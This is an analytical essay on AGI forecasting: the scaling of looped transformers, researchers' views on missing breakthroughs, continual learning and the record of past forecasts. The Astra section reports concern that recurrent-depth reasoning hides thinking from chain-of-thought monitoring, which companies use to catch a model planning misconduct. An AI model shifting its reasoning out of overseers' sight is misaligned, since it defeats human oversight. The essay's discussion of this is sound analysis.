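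This is good evidence that repeated revision helps with a narrow kind of problem. The puzzle-solving networks can't do anything else, so they give little reason to think a tiny looped network could replace a large language model.

HRM-Text (2026) applied a similar design to language. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has a billion parameters, cost about $1,500 to train and does about as well on reasoning benchmarks as open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. However, the model was trained on questions with answers instead of raw text, so the loop may not explain its performance.

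### What a repeated layer is worth

A developer with a fixed compute budget can spend it on extra passes or on extra layers with their own weights. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the difference with 116 training runs. Every model applied 20 layers to each token, but the looped ones got there by repeating a smaller block. At equal compute, they predicted text less well:

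| Passes | Distinct layers | Parameters, relative to an ordinary model of equal width | Extra loss at equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100% | – |
| 2 | 12 | 61% | 0.03–0.06 |
| 4 | 8 | 41% | 0.05–0.08 |
| 8 | 6 | 31% | 0.09–0.12 |

They summarised the results by adding one term to the Chinchilla formula:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

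*N*<sub>once</sub> is the number of parameters outside the loop, *N*<sub>rec</sub> is the number inside it, and *r* is the number of passes. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four separate blocks, and if it were 0, repeating the block would not help. The best fit is 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53, so a block that runs four times is as good as 4<sup>0.46</sup>, or about 1.9, separate blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes predicts text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

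The formula gives every model the same exponents, so it can't show whether the looped models' line has a different slope. A larger run is better evidence. At about 20 times the biggest budget in the main experiment, a looped model with four passes still trailed by 0.061, well within the earlier range.

The value of φ fell to 0.38 when training sent corrections back through only the last few passes, a shortcut that Huginn uses. It rose to 0.65 with hyperconnections, which carry the state between passes along several parallel channels.

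*Parcae*, a paper by Hayden Prairie and colleagues from the same month, is more favourable to loops because it holds different quantities fixed. Chen and colleagues report that Parcae's looped models had a lower loss than ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters and the same amount of data. That comparison gives the looped models more compute, since they process each token several times. *Parcae* also calculates how to divide compute between passes and data for a model of fixed size. This helps developers whose chips limit the number of parameters, but it doesn't show that looped models do better when the developer can also choose the model's size.

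At least one comparison at equal compute favors loops. Le and colleagues cite RINS, a 2025 design that repeats an early block and had a lower loss than an ordinary model at larger compute budgets. Whether loops help may depend on which layers repeat.

Loss also understates how much loops improve reasoning. Saunshi and colleagues compared a 12-layer block run twice with 24 separate layers, training both on 250 billion tokens. The looped model had a worse perplexity, 7.90 against 7.40, but a better average score on mathematical word problems, 34.3% against 29.3%. This is an exception to the rule that models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss.

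### A lower line or a steeper one

What matters most for long-range forecasts is whether a loop changes the scaling exponent. Suppose that one new method halves the compute needed for any given loss, while another raises the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06 and saves nothing at today's scale. With a steeper line, a run with *k* times today's compute reaches a loss proportional to *k*<sup>−0.06</sup>. The old method would need *k*<sup>1.2</sup> times today's compute to match it, so the saving is *k*<sup>0.2</sup>:

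| Compute, relative to today | Saving from the fixed gain | Saving from the higher exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | None |
| 32 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 1,000 | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 2-fold | 16-fold |

The two methods would look different on a graph of loss against date. If training compute grew fourfold a year, the fixed gain would bring progress forward by six months, once. The higher exponent would have the same effect as compute growing 5.3-fold a year from then on, which is a lasting trend break. (This leaves out the floor, which would flatten both curves eventually.)

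Chen and colleagues looked for changes of this kind. They trained families of models at budgets from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> operations, tuned each family separately and calculated how much more compute an ordinary transformer would need to reach the same loss. Some of these figures follow from the ratios they report:

| Design | Saving at 10<sup>18</sup> operations | Saving at 10<sup>20</sup> operations |
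|---|---|---|
| No loop, with a boundary operator | 1.12-fold | 1.25-fold |
| Two passes, shared weights | 1.10-fold | 1.26-fold |
| Two passes, separate weights | 1.19-fold | 1.34-fold |
| Growing from two to four passes, shared weights | 1.12-fold | 1.36-fold |
| Growing from two to four passes, separate weights | 1.30-fold | 1.55-fold |

All five designs use a boundary operator, which rescales the hidden state between blocks and adds back the output of the opening layers. Growing means starting with a shallow model and doubling the number of passes somewhere between half and four fifths of the way through training.

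Each design's saving rises with compute, so all of them make the line a little steeper. The steeper slope comes from the boundary operator and from growth, and the loop itself doesn't seem to contribute. Running a shared block twice saves almost exactly as much as the boundary operator alone, and giving each pass its own weights is better by a roughly constant factor. Chen and colleagues suggest that the operator and growth both make better use of depth. In an ordinary deep network, later layers change the hidden state less and less, and early in training the network can't use all its layers.

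The effect is also much smaller than in the 0.05 to 0.06 example, where the exponent rose by 20%. A saving that grows from 1.30-fold to 1.55-fold over a hundredfold increase in compute implies an exponent about 4% higher. Chen and colleagues tested the fitted curve on a model with 7.4 billion parameters, trained with eight times the compute of their largest fitted run, and its loss was slightly lower than predicted. They project a 2.7-fold saving at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That would be a useful efficiency gain but not a breakthrough, because a company could get the same result from the old method by using 2.7 times as much compute. They also report that this model matched a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 with about a twentieth of the compute, but that comparison includes the effect of six years of improvements in data and training methods.

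The experiment weakens the belief that changes to a network's design only lower the line without making it steeper. It also shows that researchers could easily miss a steeper line, because the improvement in the exponent vanished when Chen and colleagues trained the boundary-operator models with settings tuned for an ordinary transformer. They cite another group's report of savings that grow with scale for looped mixture-of-experts models, though that group used private data and a private design.

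Loops look better when text is scarce. Chen and colleagues also trained models ten times over on the same 100 million tokens. The best number of passes through the loop was about one with the smallest compute budget and about seven with the largest. Models with extra passes matched the best loss of a carefully tuned ordinary model while using 2.2 times less compute. This is probably because a model uses its stored parameters to memorise repeated text, and extra passes add no parameters. A company that runs out of new text might find loops more useful than they appear in today's comparisons, although 100 million tokens is a tiny fraction of what a leading model trains on.

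### Why developers use few passes

Reusing weights makes training less stable. In an ordinary network, each layer receives one correction and applies it once. In a loop with eight passes, the shared block receives the sum of eight corrections and applies that sum eight times. If the corrections all point the same way, the effect on the output is 64 times that of a single correction, compared with eight times for eight separate layers. *DeepLoop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compensates by shrinking each block's contribution more as the number of block applications grows. In models the size of the two smallest GPT-2 models, this made no real difference without a loop and lowered the loss at every higher number of passes tested. Nobody has shown that it is enough for a very large model.

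Running a looped model also takes nearly as many resources as running a deeper one. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, sends each token through its 22 layers twice. Raschka explains that this takes about as much computation as 44 separate layers. It also needs as much memory for attention data about earlier tokens, because each pass produces different data. The developers tried sharing that data between passes, but the model got worse. They stopped at two passes because a third brought little improvement, slowed training and made it less stable.

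Chain of thought already lets models compute in many dependent steps, and reinforcement learning has made them good at using those steps. A feedback loop can also pass more information between steps while writing fewer tokens. Feedback loops don't help with continual learning, since the hidden state disappears after use and the weights stay the same.

### Astra

The best-known leading model that may use looping is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In early September 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that an innovative technique had improved the model's performance but would reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, identifies the technique as looping and writes that OpenAI used it for part of the network. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers responded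 that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible.

Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra has loops but notes that OpenAI hasn't officially confirmed it. Pachocki has said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If depth here means the number of layers that each token passes through in turn, Astra can't be running anything like Huginn's 32 passes. Pachocki's statement is also consistent with a model that has more ordinary layers and no loop.

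The alarm arose because companies read a model's chain of thought to check whether it is planning something it shouldn't, and a model that does more of its reasoning in hidden states leaves them less to read. Several of the safety researchers Kahn quotes worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Raschka replies that reusing layers doesn't hide the written reasoning, and that a larger ordinary model would also need to write fewer steps. That is a fair point about a twofold increase in depth, but it would be much less reassuring about a model that ran dozens of passes for every token.

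Even if Astra uses loops, its results are weak evidence of how much they help, because OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with an unlooped version. Raschka guesses that most of the improvement came from better training recipes and data.

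## How many ideas are still missing: positions from 2022 to 2026

By 2026, some prominent researchers were arguing that AGI needed no further breakthroughs, others that it needed one or two, and others that it needed a different kind of system. They largely agreed about what current models do badly, such as learning on the job, but disagreed about whether more training would fix these weaknesses.

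### The case that current methods are enough

Dario Amodei has held much the same view since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He told Patel in February 2026 (*Dario Amodei*) that clever new techniques matter little compared with seven basics. These are compute, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at any scale, and two conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable.

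Amodei's best argument is that reinforcement learning is going through the same change that language models went through between GPT-1 and GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at fiction didn't make it much better at other text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of web pages and began to do things nobody had trained it to do. Amodei remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a crude form of linear regression. Companies began reinforcement learning with mathematics contests, added programming and are now adding many other tasks, so he expects the resulting skills to become general too.

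Amodei thinks pretraining and reinforcement learning can supply broad skills, while a model learns the details of a particular job from the text in its context window. Together these "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, although he says there might be gaps. His main remaining doubt is about work that nobody can quickly check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

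Patel objected that if models could learn as people do, companies wouldn't need to build separate training environments to teach them Excel, Slack and web browsing. Amodei replied that these environments are meant to provide breadth, as web text was, and that nobody is trying to cover every skill. His reply is reasonable, but it implies that models should also improve at work that is hard to train them on. METR's November 2026 results, in which models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement, suggest that this improvement is slow at best.

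Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, presents the claim alongside OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which covers most economically valuable work.

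By that definition, Brockman's claim went beyond the evidence. Astra can finish some software tasks that take a person a week, but most valuable work isn't software, and much of it depends on judgement. Even if Astra met the definition, it wouldn't show that scale alone had been enough. It came from OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs, but other models also helped to supervise its training, and Astra may use a feedback loop.

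Eight days later, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, described a pattern that fits such announcements. A new model amazes people and they decide it is AGI, but after about a month of use it starts to seem dumb. Schulman said it was hard to predict how many more times this would happen. A model's weakest abilities limit what it can do alone, so a model that writes a hundred times as much code as a person doesn't make its user a hundred times as productive.

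### One or two breakthroughs

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis said AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He listed continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term reasoning and planning. In a talk at Davos, he added learning from only a few examples (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

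One breakthrough could fill several of these gaps. A model that kept the important parts of what it read and discarded the rest would have a better memory, need less context, and make a start on continual learning. Planning may need something else. Hassabis thinks it requires a world model, an internal model of how the world works that lets a system predict the results of its actions. He sees the beginnings of one in Google's video generator, Veo, which can produce 10 or 20 seconds of liquids and objects moving convincingly, though not with complete physical accuracy.

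Hassabis's definition of AGI raises his count of missing ideas, because it requires the creativity of an Einstein or a Mozart as well as physical skill. But he also treats a good deal of innovation as part of scaling, which lowers the count. His position is therefore closer to Amodei's than it sounds. Hassabis said it remained to be seen whether scaling would be enough, and Amodei wasn't certain that it would.

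Ilya Sutskever argues more directly that something basic is missing. In November 2025, he told Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*) that the field had been through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was returning to research "just with big computers". He didn't think a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

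Sutskever thinks the most basic problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 110 million by age 15. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. The model stores far more knowledge than a teenager but makes mistakes that no teenager would.

The usual reply is that evolution gave people a head start, so pretraining has to supply some of what people inherit as well as what a child learns. Amodei holds a version of this view. Sutskever accepts it for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples. These skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, so he concludes that people have a better way of learning than models do.

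This is the strongest part of his case, though mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as reasoning about space. It also doesn't show that AGI must learn the way people do. Amodei agrees that models' need for so much data is a real puzzle, but guesses that it probably doesn't matter. If companies can afford the data for every important skill, an inefficient learner might still match people at most work. It would do worst in jobs with little data, including those that differ between employers.

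Sutskever said he had opinions about what the missing principle was but couldn't discuss them, so nobody outside his company can judge them. He argued that finding it didn't require the largest computers, since AlexNet used two GPUs and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that people adopted the transformer because it kept working as compute increased, and asked how a company with 50 ideas would recognise the next transformer. Gundlach and colleagues' results support Patel, because the transformer's advantage over older networks was only sixfold at a small scale.

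### A different foundation

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks large language models will never reach human-level intelligence. He proposed an alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) and left Meta in November 2025 to pursue it at AMI Labs, a company he founded. At Davos he argued that language models have succeeded because "language is easy", noting that they can pass the bar exam but nobody has a domestic robot. According to Kahn, LeCun can't imagine a system acting well in the world unless it can predict the consequences of its actions.

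Text has a fixed list of possible next tokens, but video doesn't, and most of the detail in a video is unpredictable. A network that tries to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on details like the exact movement of leaves. LeCun's networks instead predict an abstract summary of what comes next. In 2025 his group at Meta trained one of them, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms could then use it to plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. This supports LeCun's method for short, simple tasks, but the system is still far from being able to plan a week's work.

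Some researchers would say that even LeCun relies too much on passive observation. The embodied AI chapter of a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) argues that a system can't learn how to act from video alone. A system with a body can test what causes what, while a passive observer typically learns which things occur together. V-JEPA 2's need for robot recordings is consistent with this argument.

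LeCun made another argument in talks in 2023. If a model has a probability *e* of going wrong at each token, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this gives 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. Reasoning models have since written chains of thought at least that long and still reached the right answer. The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but these models often notice their mistakes and go back.

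The argument about the physical world has held up better, but it counts against AGI only if AGI includes physical skill. LeCun's claim about "training on text only" also applies less and less to the leading systems. Hassabis says Google designed Gemini to handle several kinds of data from the start. He rejects LeCun's view that language models are a dead end, and sees the open question as whether they are a key component of AGI or the only component.

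Amodei considers his own hypothesis basically the same as Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", but Sutton thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton and Javed, his former student, have founded Oak Lab to build systems that learn continuously from their own experience instead of from people. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any system or simulator, so whatever a system has learned is an approximation that it has to keep correcting.

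The premise of Sutton's argument is hard to dispute, but a system can correct some of its approximations by looking things up, without changing its weights. Reasoning models also learn partly from their own attempts, although that learning stops before release. Sutton's argument is strongest when the system needs to correct a skill that no document contains.

### What 475 researchers said

In the best-known survey on this question, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI, as The Decoder reported in *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. This supports the sceptics, but the survey doesn't measure how many ideas they think are missing. It came from a panel of 24 researchers under AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, which worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025. The panel drew on responses from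 475 AI researchers, according to Smith (2025) in *Report on the future of AI research*. AAAI published the results in March 2025.

The question's wording covers every current approach, but some press coverage, including Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, described it as being about large language models. Respondents could have answered "unlikely" whether they expected AGI to need one modest change to today's models or a completely new start, so Hassabis and LeCun would both belong to the 76%.

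The 76% also depends on who answered. According to van der Weij, about 67% of respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies, and company researchers see unreleased results that academics don't. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, and AAAI warned that this group was self-selected. If the same share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% is out of about 147 people.

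The survey also came before most of the progress in reasoning models. More than 60% of respondents thought human-like reasoning would require a system that was at least half symbolic, working largely by explicit rules and logic. Reasoning models have since become very good at mathematics while remaining neural networks, although they often use symbolic tools such as programming languages and proof checkers. The survey is good evidence of what academics believed in early 2025, but weaker evidence about AGI.

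### Continual learning as a test case

The AAAI panel, Hassabis, Sutskever and Sutton all consider continual learning important, so it is a good test of whether a missing ability requires a new idea. Patel gave Amodei an example from Patel's own business. His video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. A language model might be 70% as good at choosing clips, but he cannot help it improve the way he would a person.

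The obvious solution is to keep training the model after release, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, which the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to other numbers, and it quickly lost this ability when they taught it to add two.

A toy network with two weights shows why this happens. Its output is *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>. Fact A is that the inputs (1, 1) should give 1, and fact B is that (1, 0) should give 0.

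| Training | *w*<sub>1</sub> | *w*<sub>2</sub> | Answer to A (should be 1) | Answer to B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Then B alone | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B together | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network can store both facts. But the second input is zero in fact B, so training on B alone changes only the first weight and damages the answer to A. Mixing old examples with new ones, called replay, solves the problem here and also helps large models. Other remedies include restricting changes to the weights that matter most for old knowledge, and training a small add-on while leaving the main model unchanged.

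### Long context and notes

Companies have mostly avoided the problem by leaving the model's weights fixed and putting more text in its context. Amodei compares this to a weaker, shorter-term version of learning on the job. A context of a million tokens can hold as much text as a person would read in days or weeks. He regards making contexts longer as an engineering problem.

Long contexts take a lot of memory. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 stores about 0.33 megabytes of attention data for every token in its context. A million tokens would need about 330 gigabytes, more than twice the memory of the model itself, and ten million would need 3.3 terabytes for a single user. Newer designs store less. Patel also pointed out that context lengths grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, then stayed roughly the same. He added that people report worse performance when the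 context gets very long. Amodei suggested that models do worse when companies train them on short contexts and then use them on long ones.

Stored notes take less compute, since the model can read only the ones it needs. This method suits programming particularly well because the code already contains most of what a new employee has to learn. Amodei said that lack of familiarity with the code is not among the main complaints about Anthropic's coding agent. Patel replied that few other jobs have such a complete written record.

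Notes may still partly solve Patel's own problem. By September 2026, his podcast carried a sponsor's message in which he described an agent that uses a file of his preferences to suggest edits and clips. An advertisement is weak evidence that the agent does this well, but it does show that people are using notes for the same job Patel had given as an example of something models couldn't learn.

A file works less well for knowledge that people can't put into words. An editor may know that a pause is too long without being able to state a rule. Hassabis wants a method that changes the model itself over time, rather than just putting a user's data in the context window. In January 2026 he said nobody had found one.

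### Changing the weights

Sutton thinks catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm he helped develop. The algorithm's published tests were mainly about a related problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network that has learned many tasks becomes worse at learning new ones. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks to distinguish one pair of image categories after another. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers.

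Continual backpropagation keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the next layer. At every training step, it resets a tiny share of the least useful units to new random values. If the share is one in 10,000, a layer of 2,000 units gets one new unit every five steps. A new unit starts with no influence on the output, so the reset hardly disturbs the network. The algorithm then doesn't reset that unit for a while, to give it time to become useful. With this change, the networks kept their ability to learn.

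However, the image experiment tested each network only on the current pair, so it couldn't show whether the network remembered earlier ones. The running score might even make forgetting worse, because it favours recently useful units. A unit that stores something the network last needed a year ago would get a low score. The 2024 results therefore don't justify Sutton's confidence, though it may rest on newer work.

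Several methods from 2025 change a language model's weights during or after use. Google's Titans has a small memory network that adjusts its weights as it reads, with bigger changes for more surprising text. This helps with long passages, but the memory doesn't last beyond the passage. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tried to make the changes last. Their model wrote its own study notes on a passage and trained on them. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, up from 33%, but its memory of earlier passages got worse as it learned new ones.

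In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta reduced the forgetting. Their model has a large table of memory slots, and they updated only the slots that the new facts used much more than ordinary text did. When they taught the model new facts this way, its score on a test of general knowledge fell by 11%, compared with 71% when they trained a small add-on instead and 89% when they retrained all the weights.

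### Breakthrough or engineering?

Getting a model to remember new facts looks like an engineering problem. Suppose a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token learns from a million tokens of new experience, and the company replays 100 old tokens for every new one to prevent forgetting. This training would take about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, less than a millionth of a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation pretraining run. Companies would also have to store separate changes for each customer and check that an altered model was still safe, but these are familiar kinds of problem.

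Learning a skill is harder. Training a model on a record of its day's work teaches it to repeat what it did. Reinforcement learning can teach it to do better, but needs many graded attempts, while a human editor can learn from a single complaint. Nobody has shown that more compute would close this gap. If continual learning needs a breakthrough, it's probably in learning skills, and it would be much the same as the one Sutskever thinks is missing.

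Amodei thinks there is a good chance that the field will solve continual learning within a year or two of February 2026, and that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year even without it. He may be right about the money, but a model that never gets better at a particular job would still not be AGI.

### Can models invent?

The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against a common argument for missing ideas, that language models can only recombine what people have already written. In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which computer scientists had assumed in many other results. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables so that every three-part condition in a list holds. Trying every combination takes up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts, and the hypothesis was that no method could avoid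 exponential growth. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm without human input.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude found together. Alpöge guided the approach but said, in a remark Mowshowitz quotes, that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The 3-SAT result is the better test of invention, because no human guided the model to the main idea and it reached a conclusion that most experts thought was false. The algorithm could be described as a recombination of older techniques, as could most human inventions.

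Hassabis had set a higher standard in January 2026, when he said that current systems were "nowhere near" the highest human creativity, however many Erdős problems (questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős) they solved. For him, true invention means proposing a great conjecture or a new theory of physics. The later proofs are far more impressive than the results he was discussing, but they don't meet this standard, since Bernhard Riemann posed his question in 1859. They show that models can invent methods. It remains unclear whether models can choose new questions worth asking, and their poor results on METR's judgement tasks are a reason for doubt.

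Mathematics also offers unusually clear feedback. An AI system looking for a better learning method can get feedback from test scores, but each score requires a training run, and small runs may not reveal a method that helps only at large scale. An AI that can discover an algorithm for 3-SAT may well be able to discover the missing ideas for AGI, but the search could be slow and expensive.

The companies haven't described how they trained the models that found these results. If they used roughly the published methods, those methods can produce a kind of invention that many sceptics had ruled out. If they used a new method, fewer ideas may still be missing than outsiders think.

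### How long the missing ideas might take

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody can know how many steps remain or when they will come. Even inventors have been badly wrong about their own fields. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* gives the example of Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away and flew two years later. Wright's mistake is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it is still possible to work out what a given number of missing ideas would imply.

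Suppose again that ideas arrive at random, at a constant average rate of *r* a year. If researchers have to find the ideas one after another, the probability of finding at least *k* of them within *t* years is

$$P = 1 - e^{-rt}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{(rt)^i}{i!}.$$

If they can look for all *k* at the same time, each at the full rate, it is (1 − *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>)<sup>*k*</sup>. At a rate of 0.4 a year, or one idea every two and a half years on average, the results are:

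| Ideas missing | Within 3 years, in sequence | Within 3 years, in parallel | Within 10 years, in sequence | Within 10 years, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 34% | 49% | 91% | 96% |
| 3 | 12% | 34% | 76% | 95% |
| 6 | 0.15% | 12% | 21% | 90% |

Whether one idea is missing or three matters much more for a three-year forecast than for a ten-year one. Someone who agrees with Hassabis and someone who expects a few more breakthroughs than he does could therefore have similar expectations for 2036.

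The parallel columns apply only if looking for one idea takes nothing away from the search for the others. If a fixed group of researchers divides its time among three ideas and shifts that time to the remaining ones as it finds each, the chance of finding all three within three years falls from 34% back to 12%. Sutskever complains that there are "more companies than ideas", and LeCun complains that everyone in Silicon Valley is "digging the same trench". If they're right, there are far fewer separate searches than companies.

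The rate of 0.4 is illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it. The transformer and reasoning training are the strongest candidates for breakthroughs since 2017, which suggests a rate nearer 0.2 a year. At that rate, the chance of finding three ideas in sequence within three years is 2%. The rate for a particular missing idea could be lower still, because most discoveries will be about something else. But the rate could also be higher, because many more people now work on AI and AI systems help them. A rate of 0.8 would raise the chance to 43%.

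The model also assumes that the rate stays constant, that people recognise an idea when they find it, and that the idea works at scale immediately. Seven years passed between the transformer and the first reasoning model, and for much of that time companies were building models large enough for reinforcement learning to work well. Such delays would lower every figure in the table, while AI that got steadily better at research would raise the later ones most.

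Nobody knows the number of missing ideas either, but a forecast can include that uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks zero, one, two and three are equally likely, that AGI will arrive within three years if none is missing, and that researchers must find any missing ideas in sequence, at an average of 0.4 a year. The chance of having every necessary idea within three years is then 54%, and the cases where zero or one is missing account for nearly four fifths of that. If three years pass without AGI, that rules out zero, and the probabilities that one, two or three ideas were missing at the start become 16%, 36% and 48%.

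## How forecasts made since 2020 have turned out

Since 2020, some forecasters have extrapolated from trends, while others have argued that a missing idea would hold AI back. The trend forecasts have usually underestimated the pace of progress. The missing-idea forecasts are harder to score because few included a date or a test.

### Biological anchors

The most influential trend forecast was a draft report that Ajeya Cotra posted in September 2020. She asked when a company could afford the compute to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A transformative model is defined by its impact, so it isn't quite the same as AGI.

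Nobody knew how much compute such a model would need, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. Each of her "biological anchors" is a different guess at how much computation it would take to produce something as capable as a brain with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives her central estimates and the weight she put on each:

| Anchor | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
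| A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| A brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| A brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| A brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| All the computation in animals' brains since neurons evolved | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
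| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network was an improvement. A short horizon is at most 17 minutes, a medium one up to 12 days, and a long one up to 32 years.

Cotra then estimated when someone could afford this much compute. She assumed that training methods would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the richest country's GDP. These assumptions gave a probability of about 8% that this would happen before 2030 and 47% that it would happen before 2050, and she settled on a median of about 2050.

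Her date now looks late, mainly because she underestimated the growth of "effective compute", which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the methods. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 comparison in which John Crox checked her assumptions and those in Tom Davidson's later version against Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Crox put the true figure at 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from efficiency, which grew threefold a year instead of about 1.3-fold.

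The medium-horizon anchor requires about 10<sup>11</sup> times the compute used for GPT-3. Effective compute would reach that level around 2040 (in 20 years) if it grew 3.6-fold a year, but in 2031 (in 11 years) if it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra's own median was later than 2040 because she expected growth to slow and gave some weight to more demanding anchors. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's version, its median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

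Cotra based her efficiency estimate mostly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time because she thought a transformative model would be harder to optimise for. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other.

The corrected forecast is uncertain because published estimates of efficiency gains range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Nobody has tested the anchors either, because no transformative model exists yet. Cotra thought it unlikely but possible that one would arrive in 2029.

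Yudkowsky argued that the biological anchors had no connection to how anyone would build AGI, and that some new method would make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that this has not happened so far. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disagrees, pointing out that reasoning models sped up progress even though training compute grew less from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than between earlier generations.

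Based on the rough estimate from GPT-4.5's score, matching o3 with the old method would have taken about 120 times GPT-4o's compute. At a growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, that increase would take about two years. The change of method was real, but it explains only a small part of an error of perhaps 20 years.

### The MATH benchmark

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for experienced forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% that month, a level they had expected in about 2025. They also predicted 57% on MMLU, where Chinchilla reached nearly 68%.

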